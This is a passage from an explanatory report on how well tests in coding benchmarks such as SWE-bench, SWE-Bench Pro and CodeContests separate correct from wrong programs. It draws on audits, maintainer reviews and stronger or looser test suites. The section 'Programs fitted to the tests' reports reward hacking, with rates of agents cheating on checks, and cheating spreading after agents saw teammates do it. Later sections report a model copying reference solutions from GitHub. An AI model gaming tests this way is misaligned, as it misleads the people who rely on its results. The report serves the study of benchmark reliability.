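These losses are far smaller than the 60% in the AlphaCode audit. The tests are better than those of 2022, and the models are right much more often, so false acceptances make up a smaller share of their full passes. The figures are minimums because they include only the errors that the added tests caught. The weakest model lost the most, so the gap between the first and last rows widened from 32.3 to 34.1 points.

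The only change in the ranking was that GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5-Mini's programs are more robust. However, Gemini led by 0.2 points on the original tests and trailed by 0.2 points once the new tests were added, and gaps that small do not support a ranking in either direction. The added tests corrected the scores but did not provide good evidence that the original tests had ranked any of these models wrongly.

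Shi and colleagues suggest that the same approach could strengthen the tests for software repairs, as in SWE-bench. But any added test could be wrong and reject a correct program.

### Programs fitted to the tests

The leap-year program passes by accident. Its author tried to solve the whole problem and made a mistake that the tests missed. A program can also pass because a person or process fitted it to the tests. Both count as full passes, but the leap-year program is right for more than 99% of years, while a program fitted to five known years may be useless for any other.

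Programs can become fitted to a score without anyone intending to cheat. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examines searches in which a language model proposes many programs and the system keeps those with the best scores. This selection gradually fits the programs to the particular settings that the score measures. Fitted programs can still be correct. In one of the paper's categories, eight of nine still gave correct results on a setting that the designers had held back, but ran slower there than the program the search had started from. According to the paper, not every program that does worse on new settings should be treated as gaming, because such failures can have other causes.

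Models sometimes cheat on purpose by satisfying the automatic check instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026 the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These rates cover all kinds of cheating, so they don't measure how often models write programs just to pass the tests.

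The rate also depends on what an agent knows about the check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. These conditions made cheating easier to justify than a normal benchmark does, so the 33% is not an estimate of the typical rate.

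Hidden tests are the main protection, provided the model cannot guess them. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, three of the twelve task descriptions revealed the held-out setting, and in each case at least one model used it. When the tests stay hidden, fitting the visible tests earns much less under strict scoring than under partial credit. MirrorCode hides about a third of its tests, so a program that reproduced only the visible results would earn about two thirds of the partial credit but a strict score of zero.

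## Software patches that pass the tests but fail closer checks

A contest problem specifies what a program must do, but a repair to existing software has to meet unwritten requirements. It must fix the reported fault without breaking the rest of the program, and the project's maintainers must be willing to accept it. Tests cover only some of these requirements, so a patch can get full marks under both strict scoring and partial credit and still be unusable.

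### How SWE-bench makes and scores a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. Users report faults or request features in posts called issues. Programmers propose changes by sending a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the repair, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

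The code bases average 438,000 lines, and the developers' own repairs, known as gold patches, change an average of 33 lines. A model's patch must pass every fail-to-pass test, which checks the repair, and every pass-to-pass test, which checks older functions. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial repair therefore scores the same as an attempt with no valid patch.

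An all-or-nothing rule suits these test suites because, as in SWE-EVO, an agent that changed nothing would pass most of the tests. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, while the median task has 51 tests of older functions, so such an agent would pass about 51 of 52. But the rule also relies heavily on the single test of the repair. The developers wrote that test to check their own patch and had no reason to guard against all the other ways a model might get the repair wrong.

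### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers met the same problem in the automatic program repair systems they built long before language models could do the job. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, call a patch plausible if it produces the right output for every input in the test suite. A correct patch actually removes the fault. It may differ from the developers' patch, as 45 of 177 correct patches did in a study cited by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*.

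Qi and colleagues re-examined three repair systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Each system made many small changes to a faulty program, ran the tests on the changed versions and accepted any version that passed. For each kind of patch, the table gives the number of faults for which each system had at least one.

| System | Faults attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
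|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Of the 133 reported repairs, 78 did not even pass the tests. Some test scripts had checked only that the program finished without an error code, ignoring its output. Wu and colleagues add that the tests for the programming language PHP used the patched software to help check its own results.

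Most of the plausible patches were wrong as well, usually because they deleted code. Of 110 plausible GenProg patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion and only 5 were correct, according to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016). If a feature crashes, deleting it stops the crash, and the patch passes if no test needs the feature. Some patches removed safety checks and opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that can only remove or bypass code. It found plausible patches for 27 faults and correct ones for 3, which matched the best of the three earlier systems.

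They also repeated the GenProg runs that had produced wrong patches, using corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the remaining faults. GenProg then found no patches at all. It used the number of tests passed to steer its search, but this partial credit gave it little guidance because most of the faults made only one test fail. A program with such a fault already passed every other test, so no intermediate version could score higher.

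These proportions do not apply to language models. GenProg had only test results to guide it, with no description of the fault, so it tended to produce patches that passed the tests without fixing the fault. A language model is given a description of the issue, and its patch is usually aimed at solving it, so its wrong patches should be rarer and closer to correct.

### Stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified

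Most later studies use SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that people had checked for unfair tests, though audits later found faults in some of these too. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened its tests with the model GPT-5. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, and writes new tests for more corner cases. It then loosens any test that depends on incidental details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
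2. An analysis program finds the nearby lines of code that affect the repaired lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has reached.
3. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the gold patch that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each version really behaves differently.
4. If a wrong version passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If a version that is equivalent to the gold patch fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

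The astronomy library astropy reads data files in which the word NO marks a missing value, and one task was to make it ignore capitalisation. One altered version recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed the original tests because they contained only the first two spellings, but the third step can find this kind of error.

The top 30 agents on the public leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. Yu and colleagues then ran the stronger tests on these patches, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. Harder tasks did not have better tests, as scores fell by an average of 16.46 points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, each of which at least one agent had solved.

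The results also suggest that better models make errors that the developers' tests are less likely to catch. Yu and colleagues tested 29 models that all worked through a plain command line. Under stronger tests, Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 8.0% to 5.6%. If the stronger tests are right, 42.0% of Opus's attempts were wrong, and the developers' tests had accepted 39% of those, compared with only 2.5% of Llama 4 Scout's wrong attempts. Strong models still lose about a fifth of their full passes under the stronger tests, even though they are right much more often.

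#### The effect on rankings

All 30 agents on the main leaderboard changed rank. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro rose from second to first with 65.4%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard may not reflect the agents' true abilities. But its top 30 places were already close, with only 42 tasks between first and last. TRAE originally led live-SWE-agent by seven tasks. By the test given earlier for separating two models, that lead is enough only if the two agents disagreed on nine tasks or fewer. The new lead of 16 tasks is enough only if they disagreed on 56 or fewer. Among the 29 command-line models, whose original scores ranged from 8% to 74%, 17 kept their rank and none moved more than three places. Weak tests therefore inflated every score but changed the order mainly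 where scores were already close.

#### How many of the rejections are right

A stronger test suite can reject correct patches if its tests require more than the issue does. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks (10.6%) enforced details of the gold patch. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain data. The developers' fix also cut the displayed text to 42 characters, and the new tests required that limit even though the issue did not.

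Yu and colleagues revised or removed the faulty checks, and the count of 2,184 rejected patches is based on the corrected tests. Excluding the 53 tasks whose tests needed correction reduces the count to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original 11,041 patches. The main result holds without those tasks, but they account for almost a quarter of the rejections.

Two of the researchers also read 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error.

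| Type of error | Patches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete repair | 35 |
| Wrong type of data | 7 |
| Mishandled boundary case, such as an empty input | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

A patch for Django, a toolkit for building websites, is an example of wrong logic. Django's "Save as new" button creates a new record, so according to the issue, users with permission to add records should see it. The old code checked for permission to change records instead. The agent's patch required both permissions, and the original tests didn't include a user who only had permission to add records.

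The table describes the errors but gives no rate of mistaken rejections, because it has no category for correct patches. Some rejections are debatable. In another Django issue, the program had to pass a database password to a separate tool in a new way. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and 25 patches failed the stronger tests because they did not. These patches break if someone sets a number as the password, which is a real fault, but a maintainer could reasonably consider it minor.

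### A repair that breaks a neighbouring function

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, developed a similar method called PROBE, which filters its new tests more heavily. It also makes small changes to the gold patch and looks for altered versions that still pass the existing tests. It found at least one for 385 of the 500 tasks. For each such version, GPT-5-mini writes a test that the gold patch passes and the altered version fails. PROBE then rewrites the gold patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and discards any new test that the rewritten code fails. This step and a final screening by a language model cut the number of new tests from 1,316 to 1,014.

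Their main example is again from Django. Its function `escape()` converts characters with a special meaning in web pages into codes, and the issue was a request to change the format of those codes. A second function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to undo the escaping first. The gold patch updates both functions, but TRAE's patch changed only `escape()`, so `urlize()` could still undo only the old format. The patch passed every original test because those tests checked only the output of `escape()`. PROBE's test sends an address through both functions and checks the final link.

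The new tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents, about 8.5% of those the original tests had accepted. Two repetitions of the whole process rejected 312 and 353. Li and colleagues read 66 of the rejected patches and judged them all wrong, although elsewhere in the paper they mention one ambiguous case. Even if that rejection was a mistake, probably fewer than 7% of the rejections were mistaken.

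Seven agents appear in both studies with the same original score.

| Agent | Original tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
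| TRAE, earlier version | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

The size of the drop depends on who writes the tests. PROBE probably misses errors that SWE-ABS catches, and SWE-ABS may reject more acceptable patches. The order of the agents varies much less between the two sets of tests. Except for TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, all seven agents are in the same order under both, with the earlier version of TRAE last. This suggests that the new order is not just an accident of test writing. But both studies judged a single set of submissions, so running the agents again might change the order.

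### What maintainers would merge

More tests can show that a patch behaves wrongly, but not whether a project's maintainers would want it. METR first studied this on a small scale in August 2025, when it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. The agent passed all of the developers' tests in 38% of its runs.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not fully do what the issue asked.

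The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours for the whole job. A patch that passed all the tests on these tasks was therefore a useful draft. The estimates are rough, and both projects have unusually high standards.

In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed patches for their projects. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but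 to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

To find out how strict or erratic the maintainers were as reviewers, METR also gave them 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. Some of the rejections must reflect differences of taste or changes in standards, so METR divided every merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

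The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. Maintainers would have merged about 21% of the attempts, which is 34.9 percentage points lower. After the adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The adjusted figures imply that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. SWE-ABS and PROBE rejected a much smaller share for wrong behaviour.

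That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 17 and 30 points. The gap is real, but its size is less certain than METR's figure suggests. The maintainers may also have recognised some gold patches, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison.

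The maintainers' strictness about final details does not explain the result either. They also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to one they would merge. About 85% of the gold patches reached 80%. When METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

#### Reasons for rejection

METR asked the maintainers for their main reason each time they rejected a patch, and offered three:

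- The patch did not properly resolve the issue, or had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.

Every model had patches that passed the tests but fell short for some of these reasons. Patches that fell short for either of the first two reasons did not work, even though they passed the tests, as in the Django examples. The third reason concerns qualities that the tests were not designed to measure.

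METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions could remove many of the problems. The agents had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, while human programmers usually revise a pull request several times before a maintainer merges it. The maintainers in the study also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and they reviewed patches for old issues from only three projects. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025, and the gap METR measured cannot be applied to later models that resolve far more of the tasks, such as Claude Mythos 5.

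### Rules from code review

METR's reasons show that several different qualities decide whether a patch is acceptable. SWE-bench's tests cover them very unevenly.

| Quality | A patch that lacks it | Coverage in SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Requires two permissions where the issue asks for one | Partial, through fail-to-pass tests |
| No damage to other code | Changes `escape()` but leaves `urlize()` on the old format | Partial, through pass-to-pass tests |
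| Readability | Repeats the same code in several places | None |
| The project's own rules | Raises an error without naming the cause, where the project requires it | Only where a test happens to check the rule |

Tests can check whether a patch follows some of the project's own rules if someone writes those rules down. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took such rules from real review comments. In one example, a programmer wanted to let users of Pydantic, a library that checks data, leave certain fields out of its output. The first version worked, but it changed a public format that other people's code relied on. A reviewer asked for a design that left the format alone, and the programmer switched to it. One test can check that the fields disappear, and another that the old format still works.

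SWE-Gate has 303 tasks of this kind from 75 Python projects. Its designers took a rule from one project, found code in another where the rule made sense, and inserted a fault there. Each task has a functional test for the repair and a constraint test for the rule. To show that the two tests are separate, each task includes one reference patch that passes both and another that passes the functional test but breaks the rule. The agents received the rule in plain language along with the issue.

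| Model | Passed functional test | Also followed the rule | Functional passes that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 53.6% |

Of the 644 patches that passed the functional test, 221 broke a rule that the agent had been told about. The benchmark's main score is still strict accuracy, but with more requirements, because a patch counts only if it passes both tests. GPT-5.5 scores 52.8% (160 out of 303) on this measure, compared with 74.9% on the functional test alone.

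The 34% is not an estimate for ordinary pull requests, because SWE-Gate includes only rules that a natural-looking repair could break, and every task has at least one. It also leaves out comments about naming, formatting and documentation, because tests can't reliably check them. It therefore covers the last row of the table above and some of the second, but not readability.

They then ran the same tasks without telling the agents the rules. The number of patches that passed both tests fell from 423 to 360, and about half of the patches that passed the functional test now broke the rule. Agents on SWE-bench usually aren't told the rules either, since bug reports seldom list a project's conventions. Agents followed the rules more often when told them, but stating the rules may have made the repairs harder. GPT-5.4-mini passed the functional test on 71.6% of tasks when it wasn't told the rule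 and on 61.7% when it was. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so part of that difference may be chance.

### Whether newer models write better patches

SWE-Gate gives some evidence that models with more full passes also write better patches in other respects, in which case the strict score could serve as a rough guide to overall quality. GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest of the four models, broke the rule in over half of its functional passes, while GPT-5.5 broke it in fewer than a third. The three stronger models are too close to rank on this measure.

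METR's maintainers also saw improvement, though it did not always show in the merge rate. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse. Models with nearly the same strict score can therefore leave a maintainer with quite different amounts of work.

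METR also estimated that the adjusted merge rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, though it treats this trend as weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release. On scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

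Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared an older and a newer model from each of two companies on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 133 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 108, while DeepSeek V3.2 resolved 133 and DeepSeek R1 resolved 79. To avoid comparing patches for different problems, they looked mainly at tasks that both models in a pair had resolved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. They analyzed the patches with CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of security, reliability and maintenance problems, and CodeScene, which rates how easy the code is to maintain.

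Neither program found a significant difference between old and new models. The newer Claude model wrote shorter patches, with a median of three changed lines compared with six for the older one, but the newer DeepSeek model wrote longer patches than its predecessor. Patches from both newer models used up to 2% more memory when the tests ran.

This is weak evidence that quality did not change. CodeQL gave both patches the same result on 66 of the 71 Claude tasks. Even if the other five had all favoured the newer model, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. CodeQL may also be a poor measure of quality for patches this small. By its count, 50.5% of the developers' own patches left the code with more problems than before, compared with at most 14.8% for any of the four models, but few maintainers would conclude that the models wrote better code.

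The comparison also leaves out the patches that matter most to the strict score, namely those for tasks only the newer model resolved. Opus 4.6 resolved 62 tasks that Sonnet 4 did not, and V3.2 resolved 77 that R1 did not. Sun and colleagues suggest studying those patches next, since a model may well write worse code at the edge of its ability than on tasks its predecessor could already solve.

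## Correct solutions that a strict score rejects

Tests can also fail a program that meets all of the task's requirements. Many papers call this a "false negative"; this report uses the term *false rejection*. A correct program that fails one faulty test loses the whole point under strict accuracy, but only a fraction of a point under the test case average.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a problem has 100 tests, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of wrongly failing a correct program. A correct program passes 99.5% of the tests on average, so its test case average is only half a percentage point too low. Its chance of passing all 100 is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. A model that wrote only correct programs would therefore get a strict score of about 61% on such problems.

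The damage depends on how the faults are spread. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems with 100 tests each, and 50 of the 10,000 tests fail every correct program. A model that makes no mistakes would get these scores:

| Location of the 50 faulty tests | Test case average | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All in one problem | 99.5% | 99% |
| Scattered at random | 99.5% | about 60% |
| One in each of 50 problems | 99.5% | 50% |

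False rejections cost strong models the most, because only correct programs can suffer them. As before, let $c$ be the share of a model's programs that are correct and $f$ the share of its wrong programs that pass. If $r$ is the share of its correct programs that fail, then

$$\text{strict accuracy} = c\,(1-r) + (1-c)\,f$$

When $c$ is near 1, the score cannot rise much above $1-r$. If two models have the same $r$ and $f$, the gap between their scores shrinks to $1-r-f$ times its true size.

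### Ways a test can be wrong

Some tests require a detail of the reference solution that isn't in the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint use type hints when it draws diagrams. The developers' patch added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. An equivalent patch that gives the function another name fails with an import error.

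In other tasks, the prompt omits requirements that the tests check. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues in a single function, but the SWE-bench task describes only one of them. The tests cover all three, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A test may also accept only one output where several are valid. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of topological sorting, which means listing items so that each comes after everything it depends on. A set of $n$ items can have up to $n!$ valid orders. A test suite that stores only one of them fails programs that print another, so the problem needs a checker, a small program that decides whether a given order is valid.

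The same problem shows how a generated input can be invalid. The statement rules out circular dependencies between items, but a random change to the input can create one, and then no valid order exists. Correct programs may crash or print different meaningless outputs on such an input, because they were not required to handle it.

Finally, "flaky" tests can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. About 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite have flaky test suites. Two of its tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The gold patches sort the items, but some models' patches leave them unsorted and pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order.

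### Invalid tests in CodeContests

Many problems in CodeContests, the collection made for AlphaCode, have tests that include invalid inputs or accept only one output. Of the 122 problems in its test set that come with Python 3 solutions, 35 (29%) have tests that reject solutions the collection lists as correct.

Wang and colleagues checked the collection on a much larger scale. For each problem, a language model wrote a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests passed this check. The researchers also ran the tests on human submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem. On more than 4,000 problems, at least 90% of the correct submissions failed the tests.

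Li and colleagues kept a generated input only if 30 correct programs gave the same output for it. But 30 programs can agree on an invalid input that another correct program handles differently. A problem has about 100 generated tests on average, of which about 33 are invalid. If each invalid test independently rejected 7% of correct programs, only 9% of correct programs would pass all 33. An input that 7% of correct programs handle differently has an 11% chance of passing a check that requires 30 programs to agree.

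On the same 4,000 problems, the tests also rejected at least 90% of the wrong submissions, because they rejected nearly every submission. A low false-acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that tests are good unless their designers also report how many correct programs pass.

Better tests can reject fewer correct solutions and also accept fewer wrong ones. Wang and colleagues replaced the old tests with validated ones and wrote checkers for problems with several valid answers. Their smallest version has only 25 tests per problem, but it increased by over 80% the number of problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones.

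### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to select the 500 presented in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to limits in the models or faults in the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

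| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce an unstated implementation detail | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, but the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover 362 tasks.

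Claude Mythos 5 resolved 95.5% of the benchmark, so it must have passed at least about 60 of these 82 tasks, which OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. A model can pass a faulty test by guessing the unstated detail, inferring it from nearby code or reproducing the original repair from its training data.

OpenAI found signs that its own model, GPT-5.2, had seen some of the answers before. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning contained a reference to Django adding this parameter around version 4.1. Faulty tests can therefore favour models that have seen the answer over models that solve the problem as described. Partly for this reason, OpenAI dropped the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro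 instead.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each task in its code base, running tests where necessary, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading prompts, all of which can cause false rejections. There were also low-coverage tests, which let incomplete repairs pass and inflate scores.

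| Share of all 731 tasks | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged broken | 27.4% (200 tasks) | 34.1% (249 tasks) |
| Low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Remainder | 23.3% | 24.7% |

If each task has one main fault, the last row gives the share of tasks with faults that can cause correct work to be rejected. The two reviews nearly agree on that share and disagree mostly about low-coverage tests. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed faults in them.

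Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, estimated the error rates. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, it ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. DeepSWE's own rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

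Under the formula above, if Datacurve's rates were right, a perfect model would score 76% on SWE-Bench Pro, and every gap between models would shrink by about a third. The rates cannot hold for every model, since Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, also based them on only 30 tasks and used an AI judge.

### Regrading old patches with looser tests

Loosening an overly strict test should let some correct patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried this on SWE-bench Verified in November 2026. They first gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable repair. On tasks that the researchers had not used to develop the models' instructions, this method flagged 100 of 112 known to have overly strict tests and 4 of 94 known to be fine.

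It flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The top 30 agents resolved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might be harder, so this gap alone does not show that the tests were wrong.

Aggarwal and Hu then collected 2,186 patches from these agents, across 108 of the flagged tasks, that failed the tests for the repair but broke no existing functionality. Without seeing these patches, Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests for 93 of the tasks and declined to change the other 15. The unrepaired code still had to fail the new tests, while the gold patch and every patch that had passed the original tests had to pass them.

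More patches pass looser tests even when the original tests had no flaws. The researchers therefore also used 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. They first made Claude loosen a requirement, then let it decide whether to loosen one.

| Tasks | Instructions to Claude | Failed patches that now passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Loosen unfair requirements, with the flags explained | 61% |
| Flagged | Decide whether any change is needed, without the explanations | 49% |
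| Not flagged | Loosen one requirement | 29% |
| Not flagged | Decide whether any change is needed, without the explanations | 0% |

The difference between 61% and 29% supports the flags, although its 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to 50 points. The 29% also shows that loosening tests can let wrong patches through. Of the 120 patches used to calculate the 29%, 96 came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude Opus 5.5 had also been one of the two judges and was partly repeating its own verdict.

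One pylint task has an especially clear fault. The issue asks pylint to follow a standard for storing data and names the folder `~/.local/share`, but the original tests require a cache folder. None of the top 30 agents passed those tests, while all 30 passed the looser ones. However, the looser tests would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use.

If every patch that now passed were correct, each agent would gain 33 to 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code would rise from 78.8% to 87.8%, whereas the stronger tests in SWE-ABS lowered the same submission to 62.2%. Weak and strict tests therefore distort the same leaderboard in opposite directions, and correcting for only one can make a score less accurate.

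### Repairing the instructions in SWE-Bench Pro V2

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) kept the tests and changed the instructions instead. If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the instructions did not mention, engineers added the behaviour without explaining how the reference solution achieved it. If the test itself was at fault, they usually discarded the task.

In one task, an agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test expected the name `Sample`, but the instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`, and every configuration failed. After the engineers added a sentence about removing the `.app` ending, all five systems solved the task.

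A second engineer checked each correction from the team's audits by writing a solution from the edited instructions, without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The team used the correction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
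|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the instructions do not state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them had given wrong results. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests. But 44 runs had failed regardless of the quality of the patch, because the old software could not install its tests if an agent had edited one of the same files.

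Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the repaired benchmark. This suggests that faulty tasks caused much of the earlier shortfall, but it does not measure how much, because the models, instructions and set of tasks all changed. Some old scores were also too high. Before the team blocked internet access, one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

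### Why METR found so few false rejections

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Maintainers reviewed 31 agent patches that had failed the tests, from 27 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Only one issue (3.7%) had a patch that the tests rejected but a maintainer would merge.

The sample is small, and METR did not choose it at random. The patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even for a random sample of 27, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 18%. That range includes the 16.4% of all tasks in which OpenAI found faults, but not the 59.4% it found among tasks that were hard for o3. The choice of projects probably does not explain the difference. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 22 of the 95 tasks in METR's three projects, or 23%, which is the same share as in the whole benchmark.

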